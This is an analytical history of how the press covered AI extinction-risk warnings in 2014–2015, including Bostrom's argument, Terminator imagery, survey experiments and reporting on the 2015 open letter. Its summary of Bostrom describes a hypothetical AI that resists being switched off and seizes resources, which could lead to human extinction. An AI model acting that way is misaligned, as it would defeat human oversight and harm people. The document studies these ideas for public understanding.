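# The Press Backlash Against AI Risk Warnings in 2014–2015

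## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and who gave them

In 2014 and early 2015, a handful of famous people told the public that artificial intelligence might one day destroy humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates drew most of the attention. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument at length in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about machines that improve their own design as early as 1965, but since then the subject had mostly been confined to science fiction and a small specialist literature. Now general newspapers covered it, often with pictures of film robots. Prominent AI researchers dismissed the warnings, and a Washington think tank gave "alarmists" its Luddite Award for 2015. People who worked on the problem had to consider whether the publicity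 had made them look like cranks.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. No such machine existed in 2014, and nobody who gave the warnings claimed that one did.

### April 2014 to January 2015

The film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp, was the occasion for the first warning. While it was in cinemas, Hawking and three other scientists published a short article in the Huffington Post, "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines". Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014) dates the article to 19 April and its republication in the British newspaper The Independent to 1 May. The headline of the Independent version, *Stephen Hawking*, began with the name of only one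 of the four authors. The others were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek.

The four wrote that success in building AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but they did not ask anyone to stop. They mentioned autonomous weapons and lost jobs as nearer problems. For the longer term, they argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine cleverer than people could keep redesigning itself. They compared the situation to aliens sending word that they would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether humanity would just promise to leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone did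 serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September, according to CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. Until then, readers who wanted the case for worrying about AI had conference papers, edited volumes and a few books by journalists. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than that earlier writing.

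Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter before it reached American shops. "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes," he wrote. In a second tweet, he hoped that humans are not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something larger. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) changed Musk's "AI" to "robots" in its headline and dates both tweets 3 August. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) dates the first 2 August, probably because of time zones.

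Elon Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, when an audience member asked for his thoughts on the subject at the centenary celebration of MIT's aeronautics department. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared the builders of AI to the man in stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulatory oversight. This was the most concrete proposal in any of the celebrity warnings, but it drew less attention than the demon remark.

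Musk used the phrase "biggest existential threat" in the same answer. In the transcript printed in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he offered it as a guess, qualified with "probably". Three days after the event, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described him as warning "in no uncertain terms". By December the BBC was quoting him as having warned that AI is "our biggest existential threat", without the qualification.

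The next warning came from Stephen Hawking, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* of 2 December 2014. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. When the BBC asked him about a new version of his communication system, which used a basic form of AI, he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He found the primitive forms very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people and then began to "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held humans back.

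In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new group led by Tegmark, published an open letter on research priorities after a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Gates voiced his own concern on 28 January, during a public question session on Reddit, and Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted him the same day. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* records that a user had asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs usefully at first and to become a concern a few decades later. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz supplied the word "scary" in its headline, and The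 Week's *Bill Gates* went further, with a headline saying he had called AI a threat to humans. It also contrasted his answer with that of Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, who had said days earlier that he saw no great risk.

These remarks contain less argument than their fame suggests. Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons and used a metaphor about demons. Gates said he was concerned and gave a rough timetable. Hawking gave the BBC a reason, that self-improving machines would outpace biological evolution, but he did not explain why they would harm people. The April article went furthest. It asked whether anyone could control such a machine, but did not explain why control would be hard. A newspaper reader could have followed every warning from April to January without encountering the reasoning behind them, which was in Bostrom's book.

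### The argument of *Superintelligence*

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) gives a good short summary of the book's reasoning, with long quotations. The charity evaluator wrote the review for its grant-making venture, the Open Philanthropy Project. The book's reasoning, in plain steps, is as follows.

1. Someone builds a machine as capable as a person across the board, and it (or its successors) then becomes far more capable. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced rise more likely than a slow one, though he did not exclude the slow one. A machine with a large enough lead could get its way against human opposition.
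2. Great intelligence does not bring good values with it. Bostrom's name for this is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is possible, and he thought it technically much easier to build than one that cares about human welfare.
3. The machine pursues the goal its programmers actually gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. It need not misunderstand them. It could know exactly what they meant and still have no reason to act on it.
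4. For almost any goal, more resources help, and so does staying switched on, since a machine that someone has turned off calculates no digits of pi. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008.
5. People might try to switch the machine off, and they also consist of, and live on, matter that it could use for something else. Unless someone has solved the problem of its goals beforehand, human extinction could follow as a side effect.

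In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a factory system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. In another, a machine with the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Neither example involves hatred, and nothing in the five steps requires the machine to be conscious. "Pursue" and "goal" here mean only that the system scores the likely results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest score. Bostrom devised the paperclip case partly to correct the habit of imagining a superintelligence as a very clever human, or as a weapon in the hands of a hostile group.

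GiveWell's staff called the argument highly speculative but plausible, and listed ways it could fail. The rise in the first step might be slow, since chess programs took decades to get from the level of strong human players to beating all of them. Developers might build powerful tools that analyse and advise long before they build anything that chooses its own actions, and those tools could change the situation before the dangerous kind of machine arrived. Extra intelligence might bring less power than Bostrom supposed. Or a machine might set its own reward to the maximum and leave the world alone. Bostrom addressed this last point in the book, arguing that a self-rewarding machine could still turn huge amounts of matter into infrastructure to serve its reward.

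A critic could reasonably challenge several parts of Bostrom's argument, most of them in the first step or in the assumption that the machine acts on its own. The objections that machines have no feelings and will never hate us did not rebut it, because Bostrom never assumed that machines would have feelings or hate us. The argument also did not depend on a date. GiveWell cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines that could do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, but someone who expected this to take a century could accept all five steps.

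### The safety community in 2014

The safety community was a very small network of researchers, institutes and funders working on this problem. Its oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which worked on the mathematics of machines with reliable goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, according to its own closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). CSER in Cambridge began in 2013. The Future of Life Institute, founded in the spring of 2014, relied on volunteers.

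GiveWell estimated the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each and had no figures for CSER or the Future of Life Institute because both were too new. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives a lower combined total for MIRI and FHI of $1.75 million in 2014, when the two did almost all the work in the field. That total excludes work on other subjects, such as FHI's research on other kinds of catastrophe. The total for 2015 was about $3.3 million, which excludes Musk's $10 million gift that January because AI Impacts assumed the recipients spent none of it before 2016.

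MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the organization grew from one full-time technical researcher to four, on contributions of $1,237,557. Its leaders had decided in April 2013 to put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics, and they kept to the plan. The review notes that outreach about MIRI's central concern nevertheless "massively increased" in 2014, mostly through other people's efforts: Bostrom's book, Hawking, Musk, and the two new institutes.

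The warnings came from a few insiders with a case to make and some very famous people who had come to agree with them. The community as a whole had not planned a publicity campaign. Bostrom and Tegmark each ran one of the institutes, and the April article named their organisations to a mass audience. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book. Gates fits this description least well, since he was answering a stranger's question online. The famous people got the headlines, and MIRI's handful of mathematicians had little say in how the warnings sounded.

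### Sensation, dissent and ridicule

People who look back on the reception tend to run together three things that had different causes and did different kinds of damage.

Sensational reporting spreads a warning by exaggerating it or getting it wrong. International Business Times' *Elon Musk*, covering the August tweet, described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising". The book involves no such uprising, since its paperclip machine does what its programmers told it to do. In a November 2016 response to Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), even Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and one of Bostrom's sharpest critics, agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work.

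In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the January open letter, gave a reason to doubt one step of the argument. He argued that believers in a sudden leap to superintelligence confuse what is possible in principle with what anyone can carry out, because more resources do not bring a proportionate gain in ability. For example, if each added variable doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more variables. If this objection held for intelligence in general, the first of Bostrom's steps, a rapid rise, would be unlikely, but the objection does not address the steps about goals and resources. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, dissented more gently in the BBC's report on Hawking. He expected people to stay in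 charge for "a decently long time", though he granted that nobody could know what a machine cleverer than humans would do.

Ridicule makes a warning or the person giving it look silly without offering grounds. The Daily Dot printed Musk's MIT answer in full, then told readers to get their "cursed amulets, hooded robes, and blood chalices" ready for a trip to the woods to contact Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. The joke was hard to resist in the week of Halloween, since Musk had brought up the demon himself, but it didn't show whether he was wrong. An enthusiast for human-level AI had proposed the term "Hawking Fallacy", which Singularity Weblog discussed after the April article, for any negative or fearful reaction to the technology. The term is harder to classify because it sounds like logic, but it belongs with the jokes because a label that covers every possible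 worry doesn't identify a mistake in any of them.

Only the hostile or mocking responses to the warnings count as backlash. That includes all ridicule, but disagreement only when it is contemptuous. The "robot uprising" report was not backlash, because its writer did not disagree with Musk and brought his warning to more readers. A single article could also combine different kinds of response. The Daily Dot published an accurate transcript along with mockery about blood chalices, and Selman's careful objection appeared in a piece whose author accused fellow journalists of lying.

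*If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, a parody posted on Slate Star Codex on 26 August 2014 by Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathised with the warnings, begins by conceding that the media had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit. He was one reader judging the first four months of coverage, before the "demon" remark, the BBC interview and the January headlines. He still mocked the coverage, though hardly for exaggeration. In his imaginary news stories, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and might also put thousands of people out of work, and Russia will not invade Ukraine because one particular battalion cannot make parachute drops at night. He also imagines an informative, scientifically rigorous article on climate change that editors have illustrated with a still from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, showing the Statue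 of Liberty buried in ice.

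## Terminator pictures and what they told readers

In Alexander's parody, a sound article on climate change appears under a still from a disaster film. Articles about AI risk had their own stock image, the robot from *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, an American defence computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and sends a robot assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. The Terminator frame means presenting AI risk through the killer robots of this film and its sequels, in pictures, headlines or comparisons.

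Goode (2018) observed in *Life, but not as we know it* that journalists used Skynet in two opposite ways. In sensational reports it was shorthand for the danger, and in more sober ones it was used to mock people who had supposedly fallen for science fiction. The Daily Dot's joke about contacting Skynet was mockery, but a robot picture above a breathless report on Hawking probably was not, since the editor may well have wanted to frighten readers.

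### How common the frame was

In 2012, when the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first made the news, a commenter on an internet forum checked 16 stories about it for Terminator references. Eight had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in the text, though the two groups only partly overlapped. HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came up less often. Only one story, in New Scientist, had no Terminator picture and mentioned neither HAL nor Schwarzenegger.

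This was one person's informal tally. Even if the 16 stories had been a random sample, eight pictures would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. All 16 also covered the same event, and journalists on the same story tend to borrow from each other. Still, the count shows that journalists were using the frame well before Hawking and Musk spoke up, so Musk's talk of demons cannot have created it.

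Even an article written entirely by an expert could run under a reference to The Terminator. In the Guardian article included in the count, the film appeared only in the header. Below it, the astronomer Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders, explained existential risk briefly and clearly, without any science fiction.

Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article on the institute's AI work "had a Terminator in it". She said this about a decade later, and "every" is probably an exaggeration.

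Systematic studies of AI news make the frame look much rarer. *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018), searched the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today and CNN from 2007 to 2017 for items with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, then closely examined a random tenth of the 632 results. Of those 64 items, nine (14%) referred to any fictional AI, and there were only four mentions of the Terminator films. Two thirds of the items presented AI as a source of social progress and one third as a danger that might get out of hand, with some doing both. A second reader checked part of the sample and agreed on most items, but much of the agreement on the danger group may have been chance, so that share is rough. The search could also have missed stories that mentioned only "robots" in the headline or opening, which are the most likely to have featured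 the Terminator.

The largest study is by Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had said in January 2015 that he saw no great risk, but he did not rate the paragraphs.

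Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009 as AI became a bigger subject. The concern that the researchers called "loss of control", with Skynet as one of their two examples, rose to more than three times its 1980s share of AI articles. That share started low, however. The workers ticked this concern only 231 times across thirty years of paragraphs, even though one tick out of a possible three was enough for it to count.

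That rise doesn't show that the Terminator frame spread, because the same category would have included both a calm paragraph about Bostrom's argument and a joke about Skynet. Fast and Horvitz also found some evidence against such a spread when they looked at which of the newspaper's own index terms were most closely associated with AI articles in each period. The link with "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, long before the warnings. "Doomsday" is among the characteristic terms for 2010 to 2015, alongside "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

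Many people in the field blamed public worry about AI on negative news coverage and its Terminator imagery. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this belief in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*. They called it the "Terminator Syndrome" because they thought it discouraged scientists from talking to journalists at all. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores the emotional tone of text, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. However, Fast and Horvitz, who used human raters instead, had pointed out that ordinary sentiment scoring does not capture optimism or pessimism about the future, so a program of this kind could easily score a level-headed article on human extinction as neutral.

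Other research has found a similar general tone. Nielsen reviewed this research for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that most coverage follows the industry's lead and is positive, even uncritical, though he granted that some articles carry a still from the Terminator films. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

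These results are consistent with the 2012 count because the two kinds of study looked at different articles. Most AI news was about search engines, cars and chess programs, and rarely mentioned the Terminator. News about existential risk was a small part of the total, but it mentioned the Terminator often. People who worked on existential risk saw mainly this second kind of article, and they were right about it, but anyone who concluded that the press as a whole was frightening the public about AI was wrong. Because all of these studies worked from text, they don't show how many articles from 2014 and 2015 had a Terminator picture at the top.

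### The film beside the book

People who object to the Terminator comparison usually start with the motive it gives machines. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article, and he denied that anyone serious expected computers to spontaneously develop a wish to harm people. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that the films had damaged work on AI risk, because people pictured robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" and found the idea ridiculous. A pseudonymous writer called skluug cited both remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and argued that both were wrong about the film.

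*The Terminator* handles this point better than its reputation suggests. Its characters say that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", never that it hates anyone. In the sequel, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. It kills to stay switched on, which is the fourth step of Bostrom's argument. skluug suspected that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine angrily compares humanity to a plague.

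However, a still photograph does not include the dialogue, so a newspaper reader who saw a menacing robot with a gun had to guess its motive, and would naturally guess hatred. The defence of the film also leaves out that Skynet attacks because people threaten it, while Bostrom's paperclip machine would use people as raw material even if they left it alone. Someone who knew only the film might suppose that a powerful machine is safe as long as nobody tries to unplug it.

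The robot bodies are more misleading. Skynet is software, and the films hardly ever show it, so editors who want a picture use the android. Readers then look for the danger in robotics, especially in armed robots, and the obvious precaution is not to build those. Avoiding them would do nothing about a factory system with a badly chosen goal. The Terminator mentions that Obozintsev found were mostly in articles about autonomous weapons, where the comparison is nearly literal, but that is a separate subject. The films also make the danger look smaller than it is in Bostrom's book. They show a long war that people can win, presumably because there would be little plot otherwise, while Bostrom's machine, once it has a large enough lead, achieves its goal whatever people do.

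In the Terminator story, disaster also follows a machine's awakening, when Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August 1997. Goode found the same turning point in the other famous films he discussed, in which a machine gains consciousness, rebels against its makers and goes beyond its programming. In Bostrom's argument, the paperclip machine is dangerous because it carries out its programming extremely well, not because it wakes up or rebels.

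This difference probably did the most harm to the debate, because it changes which arguments count as a rebuttal. If the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, then a good argument that machines will never be conscious is enough to dismiss it. A critic could use that argument to convince a reader who had the film in mind without refuting any step of Bostrom's case.

### The same habits applied to other dangers

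Alexander's parody on Slate Star Codex suggests that the film was not to blame for everything that went wrong in the coverage, since only two of the parody's nine imaginary news items involve films. One is the climate article with its misplaced still. The other, about terrorists taking over a failed state, opens by calling the scenario a staple of action movies and Tom Clancy thrillers that may be about to become fact.

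The remaining items are about reasoning. One begins with a giant asteroid that could hit the Earth at any time, then moves straight on to avalanches and landslides that are already blocking roads. Geologists think the answer may be to stabilise the nation's cliffs. The reporter has replaced a large, unfamiliar danger with a small, familiar one that looks a bit like it, and offered a solution to the small one. An article that starts with superintelligence and finishes with retraining schemes for factory workers makes the same substitution. In another item, scientists warn of runaway warming if carbon dioxide reaches a certain level, and more conservative colleagues tell the public not to worry because "Carbon dioxide levels are not that high yet", which is true but doesn't answer a warning about the future.

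Alexander also mocked the way reporters wrote about the people involved. His hurricane forecasters are "meteorology nerds" who use their giant brains to predict where the storm will land. His plague is completely fatal and spreads across a continent within days, and the reporter calls it fascinating for anyone interested in microbiology.

The jokes work because readers already believe in hurricanes, plagues and global warming. A silly picture is unlikely to change how they see dangers they know about from school, weather forecasts and governments. Most newspaper readers in August 2014 had no such background for superintelligence, so much of what they knew about it came from the film. This makes the Terminator picture a more serious problem than the Statue of Liberty in ice. It also exposes a weakness in the parody, which depends on the disputed assumption that AI belongs on the same list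 as asteroids and nuclear war.

One of the blog's readers defended the reporters in the comments. The word "AI" covers both the software that most computer scientists in the field study and the hypothetical machine that worried Bostrom. A journalist who asked around would have found that most of the field talked about ordinary hazards, while a few groups, mostly outside the academic mainstream, talked about extinction. "So that's what they write about," the reader concluded. On this view, reporters who mentioned job losses in an article about superintelligence were honestly reporting what the experts had said.

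### Whether to deny the likeness

People who warned about AI got into the habit of saying that the danger was not like *Terminator*. skluug thought they should stop. In this account, the case for worry is that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. The film's plot depends on the same two ideas. skluug argued that someone who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* wants to know whether machines might really wipe out humanity, not whether time travel is involved, and that an honest advocate who thinks they might should say yes.

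The denial could also backfire. A speaker who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines exterminating humanity leaves the audience wondering whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. People find the film's premise silly largely because it involves an AI killing everyone, and a different comparison would not remove that element. skluug also pointed to asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord had described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out soon after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, and how the public interest coincided with lasting political support for tracking asteroids. Ord doubted that other causes could repeat this.

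Commenters on the forum replied that the best comparison depends on the audience. They said that busy people decide within moments whether an idea deserves a hearing. Machine-learning engineers and policy staff, whose help the cause needed most, tend to be practical and were already sceptical, so mentioning the Terminator could end the conversation or even make them suspect that the speaker had got the worry from the film. Other commenters objected that people would learn the wrong lessons from the comparison, because the films spend a few minutes on Skynet's motives and hours on fistfights with robots, and avoiding the mistakes in the story would not make AI safer. The post's writer largely accepted these points and withdrew a charge that denying the likeness was dishonest.

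People who gave talks on the subject had mixed experiences. One commenter reported that listeners who thought of *Terminator* easily set aside the time travel and the humanoid robots, particularly if he mentioned the differences at once. The film made the danger feel real to them, when it might otherwise have remained an abstract puzzle. Goode argued more generally that most people will take an interest in AI only if a vivid story draws them in, because the subject is technical and its future is uncertain. Goode therefore thought critics of the popular stories should consider how to use them as a way into a better discussion.

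The reply about audiences seems right for a conversation or a lecture, where the speaker can see who is there and correct a wrong impression, but it is less useful for newspapers. An article about Hawking reached schoolchildren, ministers and AI researchers on the same morning under the same picture, which the person giving the warning had usually not chosen. Advocates could decide what to say about the film when asked, but had no control over whether it came up.

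### Experiments on pictures and frames

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing how much a Terminator picture affects the people who see it. In March 2020 the researchers surveyed a representative panel of 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a short definition of AI. They were then randomly assigned to read a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence warning that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. The pictures were also randomly assigned. One group saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film. Others saw virtual assistants such as Siri, real personal robots, or no pictures. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on it, and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition)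 to 4 (strong support).

The pictures had no significant effect on their own. The sentences had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only about the benefits and 2.41 among those who read only the warning, though neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence. The combination of pictures and text also had a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with pictures of Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with pictures of the film robots.

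That last combination, a Terminator picture with a warning that almost repeats what Hawking told the BBC, is very close to a newspaper story of December 2014. People who saw it were less favourable to AI than others who read the same warning. They should have been more favourable if the robot had made the warning laughable, so the result is slight evidence against the idea that the pictures discredited the message. The evidence is only slight because the effect was small, people saw the material once, and the researchers asked about support for AI, not belief in the warning.

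Two political scientists, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, described a related experiment on the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Carpenter and Young asked 1,000 Americans for their views on such weapons, sometimes using the campaigners' phrase. Half the sample first answered questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Neither the phrase nor these questions changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after answering the questions. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Carpenter and Young concluded that Americans had their own reasons for disliking the weapons.

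Obozintsev also ran an experiment with 176 students, who read different versions of a newspaper article on software that recognises emotions. Stressing the dangers made no measurable difference to how worried they were or how safe they thought AI was. Students who read about both benefits and dangers felt somewhat more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was the only significant result among many tests and could be due to chance. The dangers in her article concerned privacy and intrusive employers, not extinction. In a recent German experiment with 862 people, which used no film images, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that an article stressing progress produced more trust in AI than one stressing risk.

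None of these experiments tests the claim people make about 2014 and 2015, that putting a robot picture above a warning from Hawking or Bostrom made readers take the warning, or the people working on the problem, less seriously. Testing it would require showing readers the same article with and without the Terminator and asking how credible they found it. AI researchers and officials would be the most useful readers to test, but all four teams studied students or the general public.

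## How the press reported the January 2015 open letter

The open letter of January 2015 is a fairer test of whether the press exaggerated than Musk's and Hawking's earlier remarks, because its wording was mild. Musk had talked about demons and Hawking about the end of the human race, so frightening headlines about those remarks did not exaggerate by much. The letter is still online, as are several of the stories reporters wrote about it within a day or two.

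### The meeting and the letter

The letter grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended. The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without their permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the reason as "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". Staff from Google and its London subsidiary DeepMind were going to discuss superintelligence with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they may well have preferred that newspapers not report it.

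The programme had four main sessions, each three hours long and on a different theme. One session dealt with jobs and the economy, and another with law and ethics. The other two were about machines at least as clever as people. One covered how and when anyone might create human-level AI. The other, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about a rapid, runaway process in which machines improve themselves. Bostrom, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in that session. Tegmark later wrote in his book *Life 3.0*, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, that he had wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working".

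The Future of Life Institute published the letter on Sunday 11 January. It is a little over 400 words long, and most of it describes recent progress in AI and its possible benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial. The only hints of trouble are a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls" and the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists both Yudkowsky and Oren Etzioni, a critic of Bostrom, as signatories, which shows how little there was to object to.

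The letter came with a longer research document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted with advice from many of the people at the meeting. More than half of the roughly eight pages of text in the 23 January version concern problems that were already close: unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy, autonomous weapons, and ways to make software reliable. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

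"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covers the long term in its last three pages or so. It makes the same two points as the fourth step of Bostrom's argument, about staying switched on and gathering resources, but only to suggest research on them. Superintelligence comes up at the end, mostly in quotations from two earlier projects. In one, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. The other, a Stanford study, asked whether superintelligences could "threaten humanity". The Stanford quotation, on the eighth page, is the closest either text comes to describing a catastrophe.

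### The BBC and CNET headlines

The headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was close to the opposite of the truth, because the signatories had asked for more research. The article itself was much better, and covered the hopes about disease and poverty, the possible job losses and the need for safeguards more or less correctly. It then finished with three paragraphs from Hawking's BBC interview of early December, including his remark about the end of the human race, none of which was in the letter. The video at the top of the page was also of Hawking.

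*Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), published on the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt put this machine decades away. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that the field would not "grow beyond humanity's control", but the signatories had not pledged to coordinate anything. Two paragraphs in, he quoted their recommendation of expanded research, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the headline didn't fit.

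Both outlets used the word "pledge" for a recommendation. The change matters because researchers who pledge to keep their work under control sound as though they have admitted that it is getting out of hand.

### Sofge's attack and his correction

Erik Sofge attacked these two headlines in Popular Science the same week. He complained that neither story quoted anyone who had worked on the letter or the research document, and that both reporters had filled the gap with Musk and Hawking, "the collective voice of AI panic". He blamed this partly on speed and partly on a choice, conscious or not, since a reporter who called the experts would find less of a story. He concluded that many journalists were lying to their readers.

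The BBC article supports his complaint about the missing interviews and the recycled quotations. But it is weak evidence of lying, because someone who meant to deceive readers probably wouldn't have summarized the letter fairly. Haste explains the story just as well, and reporters often don't write their own headlines.

Sofge did call two of the people involved. Selman, who had contributed to both texts, told him that the purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press (Sofge's paraphrase) and to raise more immediate problems. For instance, a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. An AI takeover was "one angle that you could worry about", Selman said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute and then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, was alarmed that reporters had written almost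 entirely about superintelligence. She told him that the institute had hoped to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

From these conversations, Sofge concluded that the institute wanted researchers to explore superintelligence, but without any particular urgency. Musk then announced that he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute as grants. In a video about the gift, he talked about outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. Sofge updated his article to admit that he had either "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence" or underestimated how panicked Musk was.

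His first reading of the letter had been too close to Selman's. Selman was sincere, but he spoke for researchers who cared mainly about present-day systems, whereas the institute existed to reduce threats to human survival. The letter was vague enough for both groups to sign. A journalist would have misreported the text by calling it a warning about extinction, and misrepresented many of the signatories by calling it a rebuke to people worried about extinction.

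### Tegmark's complaint

Tegmark (2015) gave his own view in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay answering the website Edge's annual question for scientists and writers, which that year was what they thought about machines that think. He complained that ill-informed opinions were nearly drowning out the calls for sober research, and listed the eight loudest, starting with scaremongering. He wrote that fear sells advertising and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without "a picture of a gun-toting robot". Within a day, the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as "warning of a robot uprising".

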